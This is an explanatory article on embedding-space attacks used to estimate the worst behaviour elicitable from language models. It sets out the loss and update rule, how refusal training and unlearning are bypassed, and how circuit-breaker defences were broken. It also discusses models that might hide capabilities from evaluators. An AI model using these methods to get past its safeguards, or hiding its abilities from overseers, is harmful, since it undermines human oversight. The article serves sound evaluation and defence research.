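# Embedding-space attacks as upper bounds on what a language model can be made to do

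## Hidden capabilities, refusal training and open weights

An embedding-space attack tests which outputs someone could get from a large language model. The tester leaves the model unchanged and directly adjusts its numerical inputs instead of trying different words. Because every text prompt reaches the model as the same kind of numbers, researchers have proposed using the attack as an upper bound. If freely chosen numbers cannot produce a dangerous answer, then presumably no prompt can, including prompts nobody has thought of yet. Evaluating this proposal requires some background on how models store knowledge and how strong the evidence from a failed test is.

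### Tokens, embeddings, weights and gradients

A language model computes on numbers, so the first step is to turn text into numbers. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. Each token in the vocabulary has its own embedding, a vector of typically several thousand numbers. The prompt "bread needs yeast" might become three tokens, and the rest of the model would receive only their three vectors and the order they came in. The vocabulary is finite, perhaps a hundred thousand tokens, but vectors can vary continuously, so nearly all possible vectors match no token. The model will still compute an output if someone feeds it one of these vectors.

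What the model does with the vectors depends on its weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a neural network as layers of connected nodes, with a weight for the strength of each connection. To set the weights during training, the developer runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, and computes the gradient, which is how much the error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The developer then adjusts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the cycle over an enormous body of text.

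The same calculation works on the input. With the weights fixed, the gradient shows how to adjust each number in an embedding to make a chosen output more likely. Words can't be adjusted in such small steps because they are discrete. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) argues that if gradients could train a model, then input vectors optimised by gradient can always reach the model's features. This seems too strong, because a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current vectors, and an optimiser that follows it can get stuck.

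### Refusal training and unlearning

To build a chat model, developers first pre-train a base model on a vast collection of text. This gives it broad knowledge, including some virology if the collection includes virology papers. Post-training then shapes how the model responds, partly through refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, call refusal training the primary safeguard against malicious use, and note that adversarial prompts can get past it.

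Refusal training acts on a model's response, and there is fairly direct evidence that it often leaves the knowledge behind the response intact. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with each question asked in two forms. One form gave the four options and told the model to reply with a single letter. The other was open-ended, with no options. In the open-ended form, Llama-3.1-8B refused about one time in ten and Qwen3-8B about one time in eighty. In the letter form, both models almost never refused, and accuracy was about the same on the questions Llama usually refused in the open-ended form as on those it never refused.

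The instruction to answer with a letter accounted for most of the effect. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form but got right by letter, adding the instruction cut the probability of a refusal's opening word from about 0.5 to about 0.05. Refusal is therefore a poor sign that a model doesn't know the answer. But the result does not establish that either model could have answered the open question in full, because both models are small and picking a letter is easier than writing out an answer.

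Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself. CUT, a method proposed by Li and colleagues, pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice in the subject, while penalising any drift from the original model on ordinary text. Applied to Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

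Unlearning may remove knowledge from a model or only make it harder to reach. Li and colleagues found that an automated search for adversarial text failed after 2,500 steps on an unlearned 34-billion-weight model, when fewer than 50 had sufficed on the original. But they tried this on just two questions, and they also report that CUT does not stop someone with the weights from teaching the knowledge back. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, cite a growing literature in which such techniques only hide capabilities that a better prompt can still reach. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead filter out hazardous text before pre-training, so that the model learns much less of it to begin with.

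### Exhibited, possessed and hidden capabilities

Greenblatt and colleagues also define terms for this problem, in what they call a brief informal account. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if the model exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. For translating single words from French to English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because the model then only has to look the word up.

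A possessed capability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor who does not know any prompt that brings it out. Hiddenness is therefore relative to a person: an auditor may miss what a hobbyist on a forum found last week. (Greenblatt and colleagues went on to hide capabilities deliberately, behind a password, so as to test methods of recovering them.)

Without the word "reasonable", any model that can copy from its prompt would have every capability that fits in a prompt. In the French example, two sample translations in the prompt are probably reasonable, but it is unclear whether a page of vocabulary is. Even the letter-form questions raise this problem, since one of the four options is the answer. Judging whether a prompt is reasonable also requires reading it, which nobody can do directly with a sequence of optimised vectors.

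### Why a failed search gives only a lower bound

One good prompt proves that a model possesses a capability. No number of bad ones proves that it doesn't. To put this exactly, let *h(x)* be the average harm score of the model's responses to prompt *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst case over text is

W = max *h(x)*, taken over all possible prompts *x*.

A tester who tries *n* prompts records the worst of them,

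L = max *h(xᵢ)*, for *i* = 1 to *n*.

The worst behavior found in testing, L, is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do, W, and the tests alone do not show how large the gap is. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) start from this limitation in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* and point out that evaluators cannot test every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of just twenty tokens, far more than there are particles in the known universe. To rule out a harm, an evaluator needs an upper bound on W, called U. The hope is that an embedding-space attack can supply it.

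Ordinary testing can still be useful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should shift an evaluator's odds between a given rate of harmful responses and half that rate. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful responses and the higher rate is 1%, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14, which is good evidence. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the factor is only about 1.3.

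Kaur assumes that successes are rare even for a capable model, and so puts the factor at roughly 1 for whether any elicitation procedure could produce the output, however many prompts the tester tries. Unfortunately, that question matters most for misuse, because someone who finds a single working prompt can share it, and its rarity among ordinary prompts then offers no protection.

Kaur's solution is to use a more discriminating procedure rather than a longer list of prompts. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failure provides as much evidence of safety as a clean run of about 4,400 prompts in the 0.1% case. A failure provides no evidence if the procedure succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, as a very strong attack easily could.

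*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a formal argument for looking inside the model. It proves that when the inputs that trigger bad behaviour are so rare that a test campaign can expect to hit them only about once, no tester who sees only the outputs can reduce the error of a risk estimate below a certain floor, even by adapting each test to the results of earlier ones. Under the proof's assumptions, a tester who can probe the internals can get the error below that floor.

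### What text users can obtain, and what weight holders can obtain

"The worst the model can do" means different things to different evaluators. When a model is closed, the company keeps the weights on its servers, people reach the model only through a text interface, and the company can filter inputs and outputs. An evaluator of such a model wants to know what a person could obtain by typing, which we can call the text-user question.

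Another evaluator has to advise on an open-weight release, which would let anyone download, run and change the weights. The weight-holder question is what a person could obtain from the model with access to its weights. That person can feed in arbitrary vectors, alter the activations partway through the computation, or train the model further. Che and colleagues treat these as separate threat models. They count leaked models and models with a fine-tuning service alongside open ones, so the weight-holder question can apply to closed models too. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possessing a capability applies to the text-user question, and they state that it excludes capabilities that fine-tuning could easily elicit.

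Mistakes about what someone with the weights can make a model do are harder to correct. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the open-weight release of a model with dangerous capabilities as a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse, since nobody can recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must consider malicious fine-tuning, but acknowledges that it remains unclear how to estimate that worst case rigorously.

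An embedding-space attack requires the weights, but it is relevant to both the text-user question and the weight-holder question. It tests the model more harshly than a text user can. It is also one of several attacks available to someone who holds the weights, so a failed attack again gives only a lower bound on what that person can make the model do.

### Two measures: WMDP-Bio and StrongREJECT

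Most of the experiments on these questions report one of two scores. One is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li and colleagues built and from which Epifantsev and colleagues drew their questions. Experts wrote four-option questions on dual-use biology, which is knowledge that serves medicine but could also serve a weapons programme. They chose topics that lead up to, are closely related to or form part of the dangerous material, and removed whatever they judged sensitive. The 2024 paper lists 1,520 biology questions, and the public set has 1,273. The score is the percentage answered correctly, and guessing gives 25% on average. Che and colleagues measured 70% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any unlearning.

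Li and colleagues say that a low WMDP-Bio score suggests a model lacks knowledge a malicious user would need, but a high score does not make a model unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a sequence of steps. O'Brien and colleagues add that real biological risk may depend on abilities the benchmark does not test, such as using tools. Asking for a letter as the answer also largely prevents refusals, so WMDP-Bio provides almost no evidence of whether refusal training works.

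A multiple-choice score can also overstate knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They then discarded 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other language models could answer them from the options alone. So if an attack raises an unlearned model's score from 25% to 46%, the model may simply be picking the longest options, without having regained any knowledge of biology.

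StrongREJECT measures something else: how far a response helps with a harmful request. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed it because many earlier graders counted a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round refusal training) as a success whenever the model failed to refuse, even if the response was gibberish. In the StrongREJECT grader, a second language model reads the request and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. The formula is

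score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where *refused* is 0 or 1 and the two ratings, given from 1 to 5, rescale to run from 0 to 1. A response that is no refusal, with 4 out of 5 for specific and 5 out of 5 for convincing, gets (0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.875. Against human ratings of 1,361 responses the grader's average error was 0.077. Merely checking for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.484 on average. That comparison covered text jailbreaks only, so it is weaker support for using the grader on responses to optimised vectors.

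The score mixes willingness with ability. Refusals and nonsense both get 0, so a low score cannot show whether the model lacks the knowledge. An attack can also make a model more willing to answer but less able to answer well. When Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, where refusal was not an issue, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusal in other models tended to make the answers worse. The formula also does not measure accuracy, so a wrong answer could score well if it is confident and detailed.

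The accompanying set of 313 requests covers six categories, including disinformation and violence but not biological weapons. Souly and colleagues kept to requests that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour. This makes the set safe to publish, but it also means that an attack with a perfect score may help an attacker very little. WMDP-Bio has the same limitation. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds it throughout red-teaming (deliberately trying to elicit harmful outputs), where exercises end once harmful content appears and reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could do using an ordinary search engine.

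## How an embedding-space attack works

An embedding-space attack is one way to elicit the model responses that WMDP-Bio and StrongREJECT grade. It grew out of prompt tuning, a method for adapting a model to a new task with little compute.

### Prompt tuning

The usual way to adapt a model to a task is fine-tuning, which continues training on examples of the task and changes the weights. Every task then needs its own copy of the model. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) instead froze the weights and trained a few extra input vectors, called a soft prompt. Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. The extra vectors go in front of the embeddings of the review's tokens, and training adjusts them to make the correct label more likely. After enough reviews, the vectors work as a prompt for the task, although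 they need not match any words.

A soft prompt of five vectors for an 11-billion-weight version of Google's T5 model contains only 20,480 numbers. With a model that large, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, and even a single vector gave strong results. Prompt tuning fell behind with smaller models. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to efficient fine-tuning methods, describes soft prompts as a way to turn the discrete search for the best prompt into a continuous one.

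The main advantage for an evaluator is that the attack leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* argues that methods that alter a model's internals might add capabilities the original lacked, which makes them less suitable for measuring what inputs alone can elicit.

### The objective and the update rule

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues used this kind of optimisation against refusal training in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), then extended the attack to unlearned models in *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024). In both papers, the tester picks a target response that the model would not normally give, then adjusts input vectors until the model is likely to give it.

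Let *e* be the embeddings of the request, *v* the attack vectors, and *y₁*, …, *yₘ* the tokens of the target. The tester tries to make this loss as small as possible:

L(*v*) = −[ln p(*y₁*) + ln p(*y₂*) + … + ln p(*yₘ*)].

Here p(*yⱼ*) is the probability that the model assigns to the *j*-th target token after processing *e*, *v* and the earlier target tokens. L is the cross-entropy loss. If the three tokens of a short target have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model would produce the whole target with probability 0.36, and L is 1.02. L falls to 0 as the probability of the whole target approaches 1.

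Each step of the attack changes the vectors by the rule

*vₜ₊₁* = *vₜ* − α · sign(∇L(*vₜ*)).

The subscript *t* counts the steps. The gradient, ∇L(*vₜ*), has one entry for each number in the attack vectors, and the entry is positive if increasing that number would raise the loss. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, and the step size α sets how far to move. Every number in every attack vector therefore moves by exactly α, in whichever direction lowers the loss. (The 2023 paper prints a plus sign before α, which would raise the loss. The 2024 paper has the minus.)

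Taking the sign of the gradient discards how steep the loss is, but it also stops a very small gradient from slowing the attack. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues reported that attacks without the sign function also succeeded but needed about ten times as many steps. In 2024, they compared signed steps with three other kinds of gradient descent and found that signed steps were the most stable.

### A toy model

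Take a model with a single input position, two numbers per embedding and a vocabulary of three tokens. It answers a question about bread with probability

p = sigmoid(*e₁* + 2·*e₂* − 3),

and otherwise declines. The function sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights are frozen, so a tester can change only *e₁* and *e₂*.

| Input | (*e₁*, *e₂*) | Probability of answering |
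|---|---|---|
| Token A | (1, 0) | 0.12 |
| Token B | (0, 1) | 0.27 |
| Token C | (1, 0.5) | 0.27 |
| B after one step | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.62 |
| B after two steps | (1, 2) | 0.88 |

A tester limited to text can try all three tokens and will get p = 0.27 at best. An embedding-space attack can start from B with a step size of 0.5. The loss is −ln p, and its gradient at B is about (−0.73, −1.46). Both entries are negative, so raising either coordinate lowers the loss, and the signed step adds 0.5 to each. The second step adds another 0.5 to each, and no token lies at either of the new points.

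Further steps would bring the probability as close to 1 as the tester likes. Real models have many layers and do not respond this simply.

### Why vectors are easier to search than words

An attacker can easily check every token in a vocabulary of three, but real prompts have too many possible token combinations to check, so a text attack needs some guidance on which tokens to try. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that gradients can't provide this guidance directly, because they do not pass through discrete text.

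Text attacks can still use gradients to guess which token swaps might help. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used text attack, does this, then runs the model on many of the candidates and keeps the best. The guesses are rough because swapping a token changes its embedding a lot, and the gradient is only reliable for small changes. An embedding-space attack can make those small changes directly, at all positions at once.

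This usually saves a lot of computation. In the implementations of Che and colleagues, an embedding-space attack took 600 forward passes (running the model) and 600 backward passes (computing the gradient), while GCG took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes and a few dozen backward ones. But BEAST, a text attack that uses the model's token probabilities instead of gradients, took only 630 forward passes. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found that generating a GCG attack to train a model against took about 128 times as much computation as generating an embedding-space one.

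An easier search can still get stuck at a local minimum, short of the best result. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes soft-prompt optimisation as having numerous local minima. Different starting vectors therefore lead to different results, and the attack does not prove that its result is the best one.

### One request or many

An individual attack optimises a separate set of vectors for each request. A universal attack optimises one set over *N* requests together, by minimising the average loss

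(1/*N*) · [L₁(*v*) + L₂(*v*) + … + L_N(*v*)],

where each request has its own loss and may have its own target. The tester then reuses the vectors on new requests. Schwinn and colleagues, for instance, optimised universal attacks on half of a set of harmful requests and tested them on the other half.

In principle, an individual attack is at least as strong as a universal one on any given request, because it can use the universal vectors or find better ones, so it may succeed where a universal attack fails. In practice, it can do worse. On a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books, Schwinn and colleagues got more correct answers from universal attacks than from individual ones. They attribute this to overfitting, in which the individual vectors produced the target wording without improving the rest of the response.

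Universal attacks are also easier to interpret. Vectors optimised for a single question might just make the model produce a particular answer, whereas reused vectors cannot contain the answers to questions that weren't used to optimise them. Che and colleagues used only universal attacks for this reason.

### Which vectors move, and how far

The attack can either alter the vectors of the existing prompt or add new ones. The 2023 version replaced the prompt's embeddings *e* with *e* + δ, where δ is the perturbation. The 2024 version appended new vectors after the request. In an earlier draft of the 2024 paper, Schwinn and colleagues explain that attacking the request's own embeddings risks overfitting and worse text. Appending also keeps the request intact, so there is less doubt about which question the model is answering. Che and colleagues altered existing vectors, but only those of a standard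 line that introduces the biology questions.

Attacks also differ in how far the vectors may move. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit, because they wanted to know the worst the model could do. A norm-bounded attack keeps each perturbation within a fixed distance ε of the original embedding:

‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every position *i*.

After each step, the tester moves any vector outside this ball back to its surface. In the toy model, a ball of radius 0.5 around B contains no other token. The best point in it gives a probability of 0.53, which is higher than any token gives but well below the 0.88 that the unbounded attack reached in two steps.

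Bounded attacks are common in adversarial training, where developers generate attacks on a model and train it to resist them. Xhonneux and colleagues limited the size of perturbations to 5% to 10% of the average length of a token's embedding. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, use the same kind of limit and prove, for a much simplified model, that allowing larger perturbations during training gives a better guarantee against attacks on the original inputs. *MixAT* (2025) notes that even these bounded perturbations generally produce vectors that match no token.

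Removing the limit on perturbation size can only raise the true worst case, but it does not always improve the attack's results. In the Harry Potter experiment, large perturbations coincided with garbled text and fewer correct answers. Since Che and colleagues bounded their perturbations and Schwinn and colleagues did not, a failed attack would mean something different in each paper.

### Choosing the target

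Ideally, an evaluator would maximise the harm score *h* directly. This is difficult because *h* depends on a grader's opinion of a whole written response, and the gradient does not pass through the response's discrete words. The evaluator therefore has to choose a target beforehand as a substitute for *h*.

To test willingness, testers usually choose an affirmative opening as the target. For a model that refuses to discuss baking, the target might be "Sure, here is a recipe for bread", without the recipe itself. The tester optimises the vectors until this opening is likely, lets the model continue, and grades the continuation. This works because, as Schwinn and colleagues observed in 2023, a model that has begun to comply tends to keep complying.

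The substitute is reasonable but far from perfect. In a universal attack on Llama 2, Schwinn and colleagues found many more toxic responses where the loss was low than where it was high. But in the 2023 experiments, the model sometimes got stuck repeating the target phrase. The 2024 paper also didn't check whether this kind of target makes a model invent more of its answers, so a fluent answer might still be wrong.

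It is harder to test whether an unlearned model still retains a fact. If the attack's target is the fact itself, the gradient depends on the answer, and the optimised vectors may carry the answer into the model. Success is then weak evidence that the model retained the fact. In the toy example, two steps made the "answer" likely in a model that contains no information about bread.

One solution is to use an opening that leads up to the answer without including it. For TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts that a model first learns and then unlearns, Schwinn and colleagues always used "Sure, the answer is". For the Harry Potter questions, they had GPT-4 write a separate opening for each question, such as "Certainly, Harry's two best friends are", and checked that none gave the answer away. Che and colleagues instead optimised their universal attack on 64 multiple-choice questions set aside from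 WMDP-Bio. Such an attack can't contain the answers to the other questions, though it might still make the model use a general trick, such as favouring the longest option.

### Why nobody can type the result, and what access a tester needs

A chat interface can pass on only the embeddings of real tokens, so if an optimised vector matches none of them, no keystrokes will produce it. The obvious remedy is to round each vector to the nearest token, but Schwinn and colleagues found, as others had before them, that this does not give an effective text attack. In the toy model the nearest token to (1, 2) is B, and B gives 0.27, exactly where the attack started. (An indirect route sometimes works: they also got a model under attack to write text jailbreaks.)

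Rounding does not reveal what a soft prompt means, either. Khashabi and colleagues optimised soft prompts to solve classification tasks while rounding to unrelated texts they had chosen, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. They tried 62 such texts on each of five tasks with a version of GPT-2. On average, the rounded prompts matched the chosen texts almost word for word, and accuracy fell by only about 2% compared with unconstrained soft prompts. A soft prompt that classifies film reviews could therefore round to an instruction for a different task.

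To run the attack, a tester needs to feed vectors into the model without going through the tokenizer, and to get gradients back. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can do both. Gradients may be unnecessary for some purposes. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) reports unsafe responses from six open-weight models after adding only random noise to the prompt's embeddings.

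With a closed model, an outside evaluator who has only the text interface can do neither. Vectors from an open model don't help, because they don't transfer directly between different models' embedding spaces. The company can run the attack itself or give evaluators more access. Casper and colleagues describe what they call de facto white-box access, in which auditors run whatever procedures they like on the model through a programming interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. Such an interface is hard to design, because some of the numbers auditors might ask for would let them reconstruct the weights. The alternative is for auditors to work in a secure room at the company, much as nuclear inspectors work on site.

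## The argument that embedding attacks bound text prompts

Nobody can type the vectors that an embedding-space attack finds, so an evaluator needs an argument to get from the attack's result to a claim about prompts. The argument has four premises:

1. Every text prompt is a point in embedding space, so the best score over embeddings is at least as high as the best score over text.
2. The optimiser finds the best score over embeddings.
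3. The score measures the capability of concern.
4. The attackers of concern can use only the model's inputs.

If all four premises hold and the attack fails, no prompt can bring out the capability. Premise 1 is a mathematical fact as long as the search is wide enough. Premise 2 is an uncertain assumption about the optimiser, and it causes most of the doubt about the argument.

### The best text, the best vectors and what the attack found

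It helps to keep three numbers apart. All of them use *h*, the average harm score of the model's responses to an input:

- T is the highest *h* that any text prompt reaches (the worst case over text, which went by W above).
- S is the highest *h* over all the vector sequences that the attack may use.
- F is the highest *h* among the vectors that the attack actually tried.

F ≤ S always holds, because the attack can only try vectors it may use. T ≤ S holds if those vectors include every text prompt. But nothing orders T and F. The toy model of the previous section, where *h* is the probability of answering a question about bread, shows both orders:

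| Search in the toy model | T | S | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, two steps of 0.5 from token B | 0.27 | 1 | 0.88 |
| No limit, one step of 0.1 from token A | 0.27 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Within 0.3 of token A, run to the end | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

(Where S is 1, the vectors can approach that value but never quite reach it.)

The two-step attack from B gets an answer far more often than any text can, but like any successful attack, it proves only that the behaviour is reachable in embedding space. The attack that stops after one small step from A reaches only 0.15, even though typing B gets 0.27. A failed attack therefore bounds neither S nor T. A low F alone doesn't show whether the model is incapable of the behaviour or the search was bad.

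The conclusion about text needs only F ≥ T, which is weaker than premise 2. This is often plausible, because text prompts are a tiny part of embedding space, so S may be far above T and even a mediocre optimiser could reach a value between them. But F ≥ T is an empirical claim about particular attacks and models, and evaluators can check it only against text attacks that someone has already run. When Che and colleagues describe the results of some attacks as "conservative estimates", they are making this kind of empirical claim, which is weaker than a bound.

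### When the search leaves out some of the text

The embeddings of an *n*-token prompt are a sequence of *n* vectors. A search over all sequences of *n* vectors includes the embeddings of every such prompt, so its best result is at least as good as the best text prompt's, which means T ≤ S. The proof fails if the attack has fewer free vectors than the prompt has tokens, or if it can't move them far enough to reach the prompt's embeddings.

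Length is a practical problem because a text user can write a prompt of many thousands of tokens, while Schwinn and colleagues sometimes optimised a single vector. They also appended their vectors to a fixed request, so their search covered only prompts that repeat the request word for word and then add one token per vector. That excludes any prompt that translates the request, rephrases it or puts a story in front of it. One optimised vector may still work better than all of those prompts, but the containment argument no longer gives any reason to think so.

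*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* has some evidence that the length of a soft prompt matters. Its author, Ross Nordby, optimised soft prompts to make small language models predict the moves of chess games. For a model with 160 million weights, the loss fell from 1.66 with one vector to 1.01 with 64 and 0.91 with 1,024, and it had not clearly levelled off. Even with 1,024 vectors, the model struggled to produce legal moves. An evaluator who stopped at one vector would have underestimated what longer inputs could do.

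A distance limit can break containment even with a perfect optimiser. In the toy model, the probability of answering is sigmoid(*e₁* + 2·*e₂* − 3), and token A sits at (1, 0), where the sum in brackets is −2. Within a ball of radius 0.3 around A, the sum can rise by at most 0.3 × √5, or about 0.67, which gives a probability of sigmoid(−1.33), or 0.21. Tokens B and C, which lie outside the ball, both reach 0.27.

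The balls used in practice can be much smaller than this relative to the spacing of the tokens. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the distances between all 30,522 token embeddings of BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The closest pair differed by 0.030 in the coordinate where they differed most. The perturbations they allowed were mostly 0.001 or 0.002 per coordinate, which is 30 or 15 times smaller, so a ball of that size around a prompt contains no text except the prompt itself. The containment argument therefore does not apply. Results from bounded attacks may still correlate with results from text attacks, but experiments would have to establish this.

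### Gradient masking

Researchers on image classifiers went through a long period of trusting failed attacks. They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network get them wrong, such as a cat photo that a classifier labels as a truck after tiny changes to the pixels. Several groups published defences that seemed to stop gradient-based attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine such defences from a single conference, all claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient. Adapted attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly, and four of the defences, taken on their own, ended with 0% accuracy.

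This is generally called gradient masking. Bad inputs still exist, but the gradient no longer leads to them. In the notation above, the defence lowers F but does not change S. A defence can mask the gradient by including an operation that has no usable gradient, by changing the input at random so that the gradient is noisy, or by making the computation so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

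Suppose the toy model first rounds every input number to one decimal place. The three tokens' numbers need no rounding, so T is still 0.27, and S is still 1. But a small change to the input now usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero, and an attack that starts from A stays there and gives F = 0.12. Athalye and colleagues devised a method for such cases that runs the model with the rounding but computes the gradient as if the rounding were absent. With this method, two steps of 0.5 from A give F = 0.73.

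Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of masking, one of which is that an attack with no limit on distortion succeeds less than 100% of the time. For an image classifier, this is good evidence that the attack is bad, because an attacker without limits can replace a photo of a cat with one of a truck. The test applies fairly well to refusal training if the model can clearly produce the answer when it doesn't refuse. It applies poorly to unlearning, because the evaluator is trying to find out whether any input can elicit the answer, and a success rate well below 100% may be correct.

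The other symptoms appear when attacks are compared. A defence is suspect if a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, if attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, if random sampling succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail, or if larger perturbations don't help the attack. These comparisons take little effort and are worth making. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the list does not describe every case of masking, so a defence that shows none of the symptoms may still depend on masking.

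### Failed attacks on language models

Circuit breakers are safety training that disrupts a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) tested two models trained with this method against several attacks, including an embedding-space attack. That attack succeeded on 15.7% of harmful requests for a Mistral model and 9.6% for a Llama model, which made both models appear remarkably robust.

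Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted these figures because unlimited continuous attacks normally reach 100% in other domains. They switched to signed gradient steps and started from the embeddings of a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's, which raised success to 57.2% and 51.7%. They then generated 20 responses per request at intervals during the optimisation and counted the attack as successful if any response was harmful. Success rose to 100% on both models. Grading 20 responses per request gives an automated grader more chances to make a mistake, but Schwinn and Geisler read 20 of the responses graded as harmful and found only one error, for a request that also had other responses that were harmful.

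The people who ran the first evaluation had not tuned any settings, so they reported an F of about 0.1 where S was close to 1. The difference was caused by a few choices that a competent team could easily get wrong.

Text attacks have the same weakness. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked a Llama model protected by a filter that rejects unnatural text. Within 100 steps, their attack succeeded 88% of the time when they optimised against the model and filter together, and 8% when they optimised against the model alone. When they used gradients to choose candidate tokens, the success rate fell from 88% to 43%. Their attack defeated nearly every deterministic defence they tried, but defences that randomly alter the input still appeared to hold 62% to 88% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't believe those figures, because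 they argue that a suffix as long as the one they allowed could completely change the apparent meaning of a request, and that the randomness probably just hinders the search.

Attacks can miss bad inputs even in small search spaces. Zhang and colleagues built a network with eight input numbers so that they could check all 256 corners of the allowed region exactly. In one of 24 cases, an attack that combined random sampling with gradient steps from many starting points missed a bad input that the exact check found.

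### Can a trained model hide from soft prompts?

Nordby gives the best-known reason for optimism about premise 2. Gradient descent trained the model, so useful gradients must have passed through every part of it that learned anything. Soft prompts are optimised using gradients that pass through the same parts. He concludes that "a differentiable model cannot hide features of its implementation from soft prompts". The argument partly concerns future models that might conceal their abilities from evaluators, since interfering with its own gradients would be much harder for a model than fooling a human tester.

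This is a decent reason to expect soft prompts to find more than text searches do, but it isn't a proof, because training adjusted the weights, whereas a soft prompt adjusts only a few inputs while the weights stay frozen. Lester and colleagues used a soft prompt of 20,480 numbers on a model with 11 billion weights, which is about one adjustable number for every 500,000 weights. Training also needed useful gradients only for the weights as they were at each step, and only on the training text. Nothing in training makes the gradient useful at input vectors that match no token.

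Gradient descent has successfully trained networks whose input gradients became misleading. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied image classifiers trained to resist single-step gradient attacks. A network can do well in this training either by becoming robust or by becoming one on which single-step attacks work badly, and these networks did the second. On one of them, perturbations computed from its own gradient caused errors on 26.6% of images, while perturbations computed on a different, undefended network caused errors on 36.3%. Its gradient was larger on average than an ordinary network's, but pointed in the wrong direction.

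The example shows that the gradient can be a poor guide to the inputs even when gradient descent could train the weights. It doesn't refute Nordby, because attacks with many steps still worked on these networks, and embedding-space attacks take hundreds of steps. Safety training that uses embedding-space attacks to generate its examples could, in principle, make the gradient a poor guide for those attacks too.

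A model can also contain knowledge that no input can bring out. For example, one part of a model might compute the answer to the bread question, and a later weight might multiply the result before it goes any further. If an unlearning method sets that weight to 0, the knowledge is still there, but no text or vector can elicit it, and the gradient with respect to the input contains no trace of it. If a soft prompt then failed, it would be correct to conclude that no input can elicit the answer, but wrong to conclude that the knowledge is gone, since changing that one weight would undo the unlearning.

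Nordby's argument also assumes that the system is differentiable end to end. Many current models write long reasoning before they answer. That reasoning consists of discrete tokens, so the gradient can't pass back through it from the final answer to the soft prompt.

Nordby's own experiments show how far an optimiser can fall short. He optimised 16 vectors to make a model with 410 million weights repeat a short string over and over. The loss was 1.40 for a string of five tokens and 0.56 for one of nine tokens, although the longer string ought to be harder. He also optimised soft prompts to help the same model predict text like its training data, but every length he tried gave a slightly worse loss (2.66) than no soft prompt (2.64). Nordby attributes such results to unstable or unfinished training, and says that most of his runs stopped before they converged. He presents soft prompts as one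 tool in a broader set of evaluations.

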